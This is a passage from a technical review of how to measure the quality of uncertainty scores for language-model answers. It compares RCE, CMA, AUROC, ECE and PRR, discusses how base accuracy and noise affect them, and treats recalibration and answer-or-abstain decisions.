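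The results for NLL, which rises with every extra token, support this for Llama-2-7b. NLL's CMA on SQuAD is 0.605 with BERT similarity but 0.426 with ROUGE-L and 0.411 with METEOR, whose original formula also rewards covering the reference more than being brief. The results for the chat version fit less well, because NLL has the highest CMA of the five scores with every label, and the CMA of the graph scores falls below 1/2 with ROUGE-L.

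RCE does not show that the degree score's order is reversed on Llama-2-7b. With ROUGE-L labels, the RCE estimate is 0.139, well below the 0.35 of a useless score. One possible explanation is that RCE averages the grades while CMA ranks them. Suppose there are equal numbers of low- and high-uncertainty answers. Of the low-uncertainty answers, 40% have a grade of 1 and the rest have 0, while all the high-uncertainty answers have 0.2. The average grades are then 0.4 for low uncertainty and 0.2 for high uncertainty, so RCE is zero. But a typical high-uncertainty answer has a better grade than a typical low-uncertainty one, and CMA is 0.41.

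A small set of confident failures would have a similar effect. If the least uncertain 5% of answers were the worst, and the other 19 groups were in the right order but nearly equal in quality, the RCE estimate would be only 0.10 and CMA about 0.43. An indication diagram would reveal such a group because the first bar would be missing.

### The case for each measure

*Assessing Monotone Dependence* recommends CMA and the C index as easier to use and interpret than RCE, because an uninformative score always gets 1/2 and readers who know AUROC can read them the same way. Like RCE, they accept any range of uncertainty and need no correctness threshold. Unlike RCE, CMA also depends on the size of differences in correctness.

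The argument for RCE is that a low CMA does not necessarily mean the uncertainty score ranks answers in the wrong order. In the second invented example, accuracy falls with every increase in uncertainty, and replacing each uncertainty with its group's accuracy would give perfectly calibrated confidence. The AUROC is still only 0.63, because every uncertainty level contains both right and wrong answers. RCE distinguishes this overlap from misordering, where answers with lower uncertainty are worse on average.

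This difference can affect a user who wants to accept only a few answers. On GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, NLL and the degree score have almost the same CMA. If the degree score has a long flat stretch at the certain end, it cannot pick out the best answers within that stretch. NLL's lower RCE suggests that NLL can, to some extent. This advantage doesn't matter to a user who only wants to remove the worst fifth.

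CMA seems the better first measure for choosing between scores on the same model and labels, mainly because a nearly useless score can have a near-zero RCE. RCE and its indication diagram are more useful as a second check, to find ranges of uncertainty where the ranking by uncertainty doesn't match the ranking by correctness. Computing both adds almost no work, since most of the work is generating and labelling the answers.

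### Radiology reports

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues applied RCE to much longer texts, radiology reports. Their main model, RaDialog, writes a report from a chest X-ray. To measure uncertainty, they sampled ten more reports for the same image and compared each with the original using GREEN, an automatic measure that matches the findings in two reports and counts errors. The uncertainty score, VRO-GREEN, is the average of 1 − GREEN over the ten comparisons.

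The correctness labels come from comparing the original report with a reference report, using either GREEN or RadCliQ, which combines overlap in words with overlap in clinical findings. The table gives Pearson correlations between uncertainty and correctness, so more negative values are better.

| Score | RCE with GREEN | Correlation with GREEN | RCE with RadCliQ | Correlation with RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
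| VRO-GREEN | 0.015 | −0.53 | 0.020 | −0.41 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.045 | −0.39 | 0.040 | −0.37 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.045 | −0.36 | 0.145 | −0.23 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.045 | −0.33 | 0.090 | −0.28 |

VRO-GREEN has the lowest RCE with both labels. With GREEN labels, the three other scores have the same RCE although their correlations differ, which shows how coarse the estimate is with 20 groups. (All of the published values are multiples of 0.005. This suggests that the software divided the ranks by 20 instead of the 19 in the printed formula, which would make the values about 5% too low.)

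The comparison with GREEN labels favours VRO-GREEN because the same program produces both the uncertainty score and the label. If GREEN misses a kind of error, it may miss it in both. The results with RadCliQ labels are better evidence, and they show a smaller lead over lexical similarity. On a second model, CheXpertPlus, the RCE with these labels was 0.025 for VRO-GREEN and 0.030 for lexical similarity. That difference amounts to one pair of neighbouring groups changing places, and Wang and colleagues report no standard deviations for these estimates, so it could easily be due to chance.

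The score also has some practical value. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of RaDialog's reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. With a related score for single sentences, the most uncertain sentence was the least accurate in its report 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to false statements that the model makes with confidence.

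Despite the low overall RCE, the correlation between VRO-GREEN and correctness was only −0.08 among reports on patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). This condition made up about 1% of the training cases. A hospital that relied on the overall figure could miss that the score is a poor indicator of whether these patients' reports are correct.

### Newer models

Recent comparisons of uncertainty scores mostly use measures other than RCE, although Abbasli and colleagues include it in their 2025 review of evaluation methods. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses AUROC, ECE and, for graded correctness, Spearman's correlation, on the grounds that no single criterion is sufficient.

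The newer results partly support the 2024 ordering. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks. On one of them, the probability of the whole answer, which ranks answers exactly as NLL does, had an AUROC of 0.847. The number of different meanings among sampled answers, a measure similar to the eigenvalue score, had an AUROC of 0.757. For long answers, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that scores from token probabilities were significantly better than stated confidence at ranking and calibration.

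No uncertainty score yet works best everywhere. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on Llama-3.1-8B while varying the sources of uncertainty in the questions. In the simplest setting, semantic density had the highest AUROC, at 0.872. When all the sources were combined, the eigenvalue score had the highest, at 0.788. RCE cannot be calculated from these figures, because scores with the same AUROC can order their groups of answers differently. Estimating RCE would require each answer's uncertainty score and correctness label.

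## Comparing methods across models of different accuracy

Models differ in base accuracy, and most measures of uncertainty quality change with it. This is fine for a company choosing a model to deploy, because it wants right answers as well as useful warnings. But if a measure improves whenever a model gets more answers right, researchers cannot use it as evidence that one model's uncertainty is more informative than another's.

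### How base accuracy enters each measure

AUARC depends most directly on base accuracy. If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, a useless uncertainty score has an AUARC of a. A perfect score rejects all the wrong answers first, which gives an AUARC of a(1 − ln a). At a base accuracy of 50%, a useless score gets 0.50 and a perfect one gets 0.85. At 95%, they get 0.950 and 0.999, so a useless score on the stronger model beats a perfect score on the weaker one. Huang and colleagues make the same point about graded labels, noting that any score has a high AUARC if every answer's correctness lies between 0.9 and 1.

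ECE can also improve when a model's confidence gets no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that states 90% confidence for every answer has an ECE of 82 percentage points if it gets 8% of the answers right, and 16 points if it gets 74% right. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models on seven science and arithmetic benchmarks. They found that training a model to follow instructions often makes it put nearly all its probability on one option of a multiple-choice question. When confidences are this similar, ECE mostly reflects accuracy. In one pair of their calibration plots, confidences unrelated to correctness had a lower ECE than confidences clearly related to it.

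Müller and colleagues also report a higher ECE on multi-step reasoning benchmarks than on factual questions. Lower accuracy alone would produce some of this increase if confidence stayed near 100%, so the result is only weak evidence that the confidence signal is worse on reasoning.

The largest comparison of models shows how much of a model's ECE its accuracy can explain. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 academic questions. They asked each model to state its confidence as a number. They also had a second model read each answer and assign a confidence based on hedging words such as "probably". The table gives their results for six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and includes a column for the sum of accuracy and ECE.

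| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.898 | 0.584 | 0.778 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.898 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
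| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.689 | 0.705 |

If every group of answers is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the fourth column is the mean confidence. If some groups are underconfident, the column is an upper limit on mean confidence. The column barely changes, so the models probably all stated about 90% confidence on average, and nearly all of the fall in ECE came from their higher accuracy. Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models generally give more reliable uncertainty, with gains that level off. The AUROC of stated confidence supports this conclusion up to 8 billion parameters, but not beyond.

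AUROC does not depend directly on base accuracy. Removing half of the right answers at random lowers accuracy but leaves AUROC the same on average, because the scores of right and wrong answers keep the same distributions. In practice, a better model also makes different mistakes. If it fixes the weaker model's low-confidence errors but still makes the high-confidence ones, AUROC falls.

The AUROC for hedging is highest for the two smallest models, which often ignored the required format or expressed no uncertainty. The judging model tended to give such answers low confidence, and many of them were wrong. The high AUROC therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

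### RCE for models of different accuracy

Among other aims, Huang and colleagues want RCE to be independent of the model's performance, and they say it is "not directly tied" to it. Three invented models show in what sense this is true. Each has five equal groups of answers, ordered from least to most uncertain, and the score doesn't distinguish between answers within a group.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
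|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Base accuracy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| RCE estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| AUARC | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

All three models have groups 2 and 3 in the wrong order and the rest in the right order, so they have the same RCE. AUARC ranks model C first because it is the most accurate. AUROC ranks it last because its uncertainty barely predicts which answers are wrong. Rejecting the most uncertain fifth raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.5%. Unlike AUARC, RCE doesn't mistakenly favor model C for its accuracy, but it can't distinguish the three models.

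RCE can also give the better score to the less useful of two equally accurate models. For example, a model D with group accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 has the same base accuracy as model C, 0.90, but all its errors are in the most uncertain group. Its AUROC is 0.94, and rejecting that group would remove every error. But its RCE is 0.30, three times model C's, because four groups with different uncertainties have the same accuracy.

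A good score produces more ties between groups when the model is more accurate, so a perfectly separating score has a higher RCE at 90% accuracy than at 50%. RCE is therefore independent of accuracy only in the limited sense that it stays the same if accuracy changes without reordering the groups or creating ties.

### Noise at high accuracy

RCE estimates from real samples depend on accuracy even when uncertainty ranks the groups perfectly by true accuracy. For example, a score might have 20 groups of 50 answers, with true accuracy falling evenly from 99% in the least uncertain group to 95% in the most uncertain. The true RCE is then zero. The 1,000 answers would contain about 30 errors, with an expected 0.5 in the first group and 2.5 in the last.

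With so few errors, chance largely determines the order of the groups. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, while the range across groups is only four points. In almost one in five samples, the least uncertain group has at least as many errors as the most uncertain one. The RCE estimate for this perfectly ordered score averages about 0.26, which is much closer to the chance level of 0.35 than to zero.

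This effect is much smaller for a weaker model. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% across the 20 groups, again with 50 answers in each, the estimate averages between 0.10 and 0.15. The weaker model would therefore appear to have better-ordered uncertainty than the stronger one, although both orders are perfect. The weaker model needs about 1,100 answers per group, and the stronger one about 13,000, for the standard error of the difference in accuracy between neighbouring groups to be as small as the difference itself.

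Existing benchmarks can be far too small to estimate RCE reliably for accurate models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the 539 questions with a single right answer, an average of 1.4 errors per group with 20 groups. Even a score that separated all 28 errors from the right answers would get an RCE estimate of 0.40, worse than the average for a useless score. The best uncertainty method on these questions was the model's own stated probability of being right, with an AUROC of 0.921. A researcher who used only RCE might have dismissed it.

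AUROC is also less precise when errors are rare, but it has no comparable bias. For an AUROC near 0.8, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05 with GPT-4.1's 28 errors and about 0.02 with Llama-3.1-8B's 169 errors on the same questions.

### Normalised measures

Several measures correct for base accuracy by comparing a method's score with the score of a perfect method, a useless one, or both. Each measure removes only part of the influence of base accuracy, so it needs to be read together with base accuracy.

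*Excess area.* Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, use the excess area under the risk–coverage curve (E-AURC). Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under this curve, AURC, equals 1 − AUARC. The excess is the part that a perfect ordering would avoid:

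E-AURC = AURC of the score − AURC of a perfect ordering

For right-or-wrong labels, a perfect ordering has an AURC of 1 − a + a ln a, where a is the base accuracy. A lower E-AURC is better, and zero is perfect at any base accuracy. But a useless score has an E-AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.35 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A very accurate model therefore gets a good E-AURC however poor its uncertainty score is.

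*Prediction rejection ratio.* PRR fixes both ends of the scale:

PRR = (AUARC of the score − AUARC of a random order)/(AUARC of a perfect order − AUARC of a random order)

PRR is 0 on average for a random order, 1 for a perfect order, and can be negative for an order that puts worse answers first. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the score's E-AURC to a random order's E-AURC. *Why Don't You Know?* uses PRR as its main measure, following *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, which compared uncertainty methods on eleven datasets. *Why Don't You Know?* calculates the areas only until 75% of answers are rejected, since a system that rejects nearly everything is useless.

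*Skill.* For a confidence between 0 and 1, skill compares the squared error with that of a constant forecast equal to base accuracy:

skill = 1 − (mean of (confidence − label)²)/(a(1 − a))

The label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A skill of zero means that the confidences predict correctness no better than the model's base accuracy, a, does alone. Skill penalises bad calibration as well as weak signal. For a model that always says 90%, skill rises from −9.1 at 8% accuracy to −0.13 at 74%, even though the constant confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Both figures become zero if each confidence is first replaced with the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. Skill is then the resolution divided by a(1 − a).

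The next table shows the three measures for the invented models. The skill figures use group accuracy as confidence, and the areas cover all rejection rates.

| Model | Base accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a useless score | PRR | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

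E-AURC ranks model C above model A, although C's score is almost useless. PRR and skill both rank the models in the order D, A, B, C, which matches how much a user could learn from each model's score.

PRR and skill still change with base accuracy, however. Suppose 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers have low uncertainty, and the rest have high uncertainty. Changing only the mix of right and wrong answers gives these results:

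| Base accuracy | AUROC | PRR | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The score separates right from wrong answers equally well in each row, but PRR rises with accuracy, and skill rises and then falls. No single adjustment is correct, because the value of a given separation to a user depends on how common errors are. AUROC seems best for claims about the signal alone, and PRR for claims about the share of the possible gain that rejection achieves.

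None of these measures removes noise. When base accuracy is near 100%, the denominators of PRR and skill are near zero, so a few errors in unlucky places can change the result considerably. Normalisation also cannot show whether one model's remaining errors are harder to detect than another's.

### Benchmarks that vary the model or the question

Tao and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an accuracy of 0.915 and an ECE of only 0.064 with the hedging method, but its AUROC was 0.601. Google's much weaker Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 0.175, an ECE of 0.298 and an AUROC of 0.754, although its poor instruction-following may have helped. Over all 80 models, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated with this method.

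The evidence from Qwen3-235B is more convincing. In reasoning mode its accuracy was 67%, about 15 points below DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. But it had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC of the leading models in that comparison, with all three uncertainty methods that Tao and colleagues tested. Lower accuracy normally raises an overconfident model's ECE, so it cannot explain this result.

Tao and colleagues did not score all the models on the same questions, because they dropped any response from which their software could not extract both an answer and a confidence. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. If this happened more often on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier, which might partly explain why Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy was so far above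 DeepSeek's 0.846.

*Why Don't You Know?* controls the questions more carefully. All five models received the same 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Accuracy on the single-answer questions ranged from 64.7% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 94.8% for GPT-4.1.

Averaged over the models, all 16 uncertainty methods had a lower PRR on questions with several acceptable answers, but the change varied widely between models. For sequence probability (NLL), mean PRR fell from 0.580 to 0.417. PRR fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama-3.3-70B but rose slightly for Qwen-2.5-14B, from 0.539 to 0.550. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models may have learned only one acceptable answer and keep giving it, while larger models have learned several and divide their probability among them.

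Adding the vague questions changes base accuracy as well as question type. The benchmark counts any definite answer to a vague question as wrong, and the models almost never asked for clarification. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the combined set of single-answer and vague questions was therefore 47%, half its accuracy on the single-answer questions alone. The PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.495 to 0.424, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. The change in base accuracy may explain much of that fall in PRR. For most other methods, AUROC fell as well as PRR, so vague questions do seem to make errors harder to detect.

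The best method also varies between models of similar size. Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
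| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy averages 0.826 across the columns and the probe averages 0.801, but semantic entropy is a poor choice for Qwen3. Many of Qwen3's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because the model gave answers with the same meaning every time. The probe could still distinguish some of the right answers from the wrong ones. Combining the two scores generally improved both AUROC and E-AURC, but did less well on the hardest benchmark, a set of medical questions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when base accuracy is low.

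One way to combine results from many models is to average each method's ranks, as in critical difference diagrams. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, averaged the ranks of 17 methods over 80 model-dataset pairs, with 500 answers per pair. Error rates ranged from 4% to 78%. Ranking within each pair removes these differences in base accuracy because it compares all the methods on the same right and wrong answers.

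However, ranks discard the size of each difference. Villani and colleagues tested two versions of their score, one that needs correctness labels and one that doesn't. The version without labels won 78.8% of their direct comparisons, but in the detailed results for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two versions never differ by more than 0.002 in AUROC.

Ranks also give imprecise results as much weight as precise ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviation of this score's AUROC was 0.063 on CoQA and 0.023 on Natural Questions. At the lowest error rate in the study, 4%, only 20 of 500 answers are wrong, and the standard error would be about 0.07. Villani and colleagues also fitted and tested their score on the same 500 answers, so its results may be slightly too good.

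*The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 methods on five models and found that the ranking of the methods depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. It also found that larger models had lower average uncertainty, which it calls an empirical scaling law. This finding concerns the level of the scores, which does not affect RCE, AUROC or PRR.

### A protocol for fair comparisons

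A fair comparison uses the same questions for every model. If some responses are invalid, a researcher can keep only the questions that every model answered in the required format. But one weak model's invalid responses could then eliminate thousands of questions, and those left are probably easier than average. The researcher can instead count an invalid response as a wrong answer with maximum uncertainty. This keeps all the questions but improves a model's score for errors that any program could detect. Reporting both results, along with each model's share of invalid responses, would show whether the choice matters. The same labelling function should label every model's answers, though its errors may still differ between models if some write longer answers.

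The uncertainty of each comparison should come from paired resampling:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each question drawn, take the answers, scores and labels of all the models and methods.
3. Compute each measure, and record the differences between models or methods.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

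Pairing matters because an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects all the results together. If two AUROC values each have a standard error of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of about 0.03. Treating them as independent would give 0.07. When a model answers each question several times, the researcher should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Müller and colleagues, for example, collected 685,000 responses by sampling ten for each prompt, so they have far fewer independent cases than responses.

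Resampling does not correct the bias of RCE, and this bias differs between models of different accuracy, so two reference values for each model would help. The first is the RCE expected by chance, which a researcher can estimate by shuffling the uncertainty scores among the answers and recomputing RCE many times. The second is the RCE that noise produces even when accuracy falls steadily as uncertainty rises. To estimate it, a researcher can fit a steadily falling accuracy curve to the data, generate artificial labels from it, and compute RCE from those. For the score whose accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, the first value would be about 0.35 and the second about 0.26. An observed RCE of 0.27 would then be compatible with a perfect order, but a useless score could also produce it by chance.

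Results for each model should come before any average. Pooling the answers of several models is worse than averaging, because it can make a score look informative even when it is useless within every model. For example, one model might get 90% of its answers right and always have an uncertainty of 1, while another gets 30% right and always has an uncertainty of 2. The score has an AUROC of 0.5 within each model. If both models answered the same number of questions, the pooled AUROC is 0.81, because the score identifies which model wrote the answer.

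Researchers can also compare models on subsets with equal accuracy. Suppose a stronger model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a weaker one gets 600. Keeping all 100 of the stronger model's errors and a random 150 of its right answers gives a subset with 60% accuracy. AUARC, E-AURC, PRR and skill then have the same reference points for both models. Giving each of the stronger model's right answers a weight of 1/6 has the same effect without discarding data. AUROC doesn't need this adjustment because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. The drawback is that the stronger model's results then describe a set of answers in which errors are four times as common as in normal use.

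Another way to equalise accuracy is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If both were right on 560 questions and both wrong on 60, each model has an accuracy of 90% on the remaining 620. The questions are the same for both models, but the selection favours very easy and very hard ones. The 380 excluded questions are probably of medium difficulty, where right and wrong answers are hardest to tell apart. AUROC is therefore likely to be higher on the subset than on the full set, and not necessarily by the same amount for both models.

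Labelling errors also matter more when answers are selected by correctness. If 2% of all labels are wrong at random, about 3% of the weaker model's apparent errors are actually correct answers. For the stronger model the share is about 16%, because it has many more correct answers to mislabel and far fewer real errors. A subset that keeps all the apparent errors includes these mislabelled answers, which make the stronger model's uncertainty look less informative than it is. Checking the stronger model's roughly 116 apparent errors by hand would take little time.

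## Turning a well-ordered score into probabilities and decisions

If an uncertainty score has low RCE, a user can sort answers for review without any labels. Someone with time to check 50 of 1,000 answers should check the 50 most uncertain. But they can't tell from the scores how many of the other 950 are wrong. A semantic entropy of 3 might correspond to 90% accuracy for one model and 40% for another, and RCE could be zero for both. To state a probability, or to keep the error rate of accepted answers below 5%, the user needs labelled answers to learn how scores relate to correctness. Huang and colleagues proved that a strictly decreasing function can convert a score with zero RCE into calibrated confidence. Fitting such a function is called recalibration.

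### Three ways to fit the map

*Platt scaling* converts each uncertainty score u to a confidence using an S-shaped curve, confidence = 1/(1 + exp(bu − a)), with a and b chosen to best fit the labels. The curve is strictly monotone, so it keeps the answers in the same order, or reverses the whole order if the more uncertain answers have better labels.

*Isotonic regression* fits values to the labels by minimizing squared error, with the constraint that the values never rise as uncertainty rises. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts with each answer in its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average label than the less uncertain block next to it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block their joint average. It stops when no such pair remains.

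*Histogram binning* cuts the answers into groups and replaces each score with its group's average correctness. It puts no condition on the order.

The table applies the three methods to the earlier five-group example, with uncertainty scores of 1 to 5 and accuracies of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. The RCE values use the definition of RCE rather than the estimate from groups.

| Method | Confidence in groups 1 to 5 | RCE | AUROC |
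|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.08 | 0.783 |
| Platt scaling | 0.90, 0.80, 0.63, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.783 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90, 0.75, 0.75, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0.792 |
| Histogram binning | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0.800 |

RCE is guaranteed to stay the same only under strictly monotone maps. Huang and colleagues argue that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve RCE because monotone maps do not change it, but isotonic regression can merge levels. Here it merges groups 2 and 3, which leaves four levels in the right order. Histogram binning swaps the two groups instead.

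*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression replaces a score's ROC curve with its convex hull, which fills in any dents with straight lines, so AUROC cannot fall on the data used for fitting. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, found the same difference between the methods when they recalibrated language models' stated confidence. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 and left AUROC at 0.610. Isotonic regression cut ECE to 0.009 and raised AUROC to 0.644.

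Isotonic regression reduces the usual estimate of RCE by less than it reduces RCE as defined. In the example, the merged answers still fill two of the five groups, so the estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 rather than to zero.

A low RCE after recalibration also doesn't show that a score is useful. With unlimited labels, isotonic regression brings the RCE of any score to zero. If the score is unrelated to correctness or perfectly reversed, the regression does this by giving every answer the same value.

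### The 2024 test of histogram binning

Huang and colleagues tested histogram binning on semantic entropy for GPT-3.5. They fitted the map on a random half of each dataset and computed RCE on the other half.

| Dataset | METEOR, before | METEOR, after | ROUGE-L, before | ROUGE-L, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Natural Questions | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
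| SQuAD | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Meadow | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.113 | 0.063 |

RCE fell after recalibration in all 24 combinations of dataset, label and temperature. The new scores come from the first half's averages and the correctness ranks come from the second half's, so RCE after recalibration measures how well the two halves agree on the order of the same groups. Meadow has the highest RCE after recalibration because each half has only 25 answers in each of its 20 groups, so chance often changes the order.

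Two details of the test could affect its results. Huang and colleagues took the boundaries between groups from the test half. This uses no test labels, but it makes the new levels exactly match the groups in the RCE estimate. A deployed system would have to fix its boundaries in advance. They also resampled each dataset to measure variation. If they did so before splitting it, about 39% of the test answers would have had a copy in the fitting half, making the halves too similar.

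The largest improvement, on TriviaQA with METEOR, may partly reflect METEOR's penalty on one-word answers. A map fitted to METEOR labels learns this penalty, so it may lower the confidence assigned to correct short answers.

### What merging costs

Merging removes the order within each level. This does no harm in the five-group example, because the original score put groups 2 and 3 in the wrong order. A user who accepts 40% of the answers gets 80% accuracy with the original score, 82.5% after isotonic regression (choosing at random within the merged level) and 85% after histogram binning.

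But wide groups can hide differences in accuracy. Suppose the most certain 60% of answers have accuracies that fall steadily from 99% to 85%. A user who tolerates errors in 5% of accepted answers can accept the best 34% of all answers. If histogram binning puts the whole 60% in one group, that group's accuracy is 92%, and the user can accept none of them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes histogram binning as poorly suited to choosing which answers to accept. Using the original score to break ties within each group would avoid this loss.

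Isotonic regression merges answers into groups only where the labels contradict the score's order. *Efficient, Anytime Algorithms for Calibration with Isotonic Regression under Strictly Convex Losses* (2021) describes it as a compromise between fitting a curve and binning, with the data determining the number and size of the groups. With few labels, though, many of the contradictions are due to chance.

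The fitted map also needs testing on answers that were not used to fit it. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on its own fitting data, so measuring the error there is uninformative. *UCCI* (2026), which uses isotonic regression to route questions between models, gives an upper bound on ECE for new data. The bound shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

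### When the questions or the model change

Huang and colleagues warn that their map is specific to one benchmark. A change in base accuracy alone can make it inaccurate. Suppose that 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers have low uncertainty. If half of all answers are right, a low-uncertainty answer has an 80% chance of being right. With the same rates on harder questions, where only 10% of answers are right, the chance is 31%, but the old map would still give 80%.

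This change preserves the order as long as right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores. A score with zero RCE at one base accuracy then has zero RCE at any other, except 0% and 100%. To correct the probabilities, the user multiplies the odds of being right by the new overall odds divided by the old ones. Here that turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The correction requires only an estimate of the new base accuracy.

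Real changes are less regular, but Hayes and colleagues also found that order transferred better than probabilities. Their system, Pinocchio, is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. On four open models absent from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.810 but an ECE of 0.259. Recalibrating it on 100 labelled answers reduced ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. They recommend retraining if the ranking also gets worse on new data, because recalibration cannot restore information the score has lost.

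Calibration remains difficult on some question sets even with a fitted map. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the confidence of three models. The resulting ECE was below 0.03 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but between 0.05 and 0.18 on AIME, a harder and much smaller set.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows that when an agent carries out a task in many steps, calibrated confidence in each step does not give calibrated confidence in the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often errors occur together. In the paper's experiments, pooling all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

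### A decision to answer or abstain

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, referring the question to a person has a loss of 2, and a right answer has no loss. Answering is better than referring only if the chance of being wrong is below 20%. The table compares two scores for the same model, which is right 70% of the time. Each score gives half of the answers low uncertainty and half high uncertainty.

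| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at low uncertainty | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy at high uncertainty | 45% | 65% |
| RCE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Expected cost of answering at low uncertainty | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected cost of answering at high uncertainty | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Best policy | Refer only the uncertain half | Refer everything |
| Average cost per question | 1.25 | 2.00 |

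Both scores have a perfect RCE, but score Q does not improve decisions here, because a user with no score could also refer everything at a cost of 2.00. Score Q helps only if a referral costs between 2.5 and 3.5, while score P helps at any referral cost between 0.5 and 5.5.

Wrong probabilities can make even score P harmful. Suppose its confidences were 0.99 and 0.85 instead of the true 0.95 and 0.45. A user who answers whenever confidence is above 0.80 would then answer everything, at an average loss of 3.00, while RCE and AUROC would stay the same.

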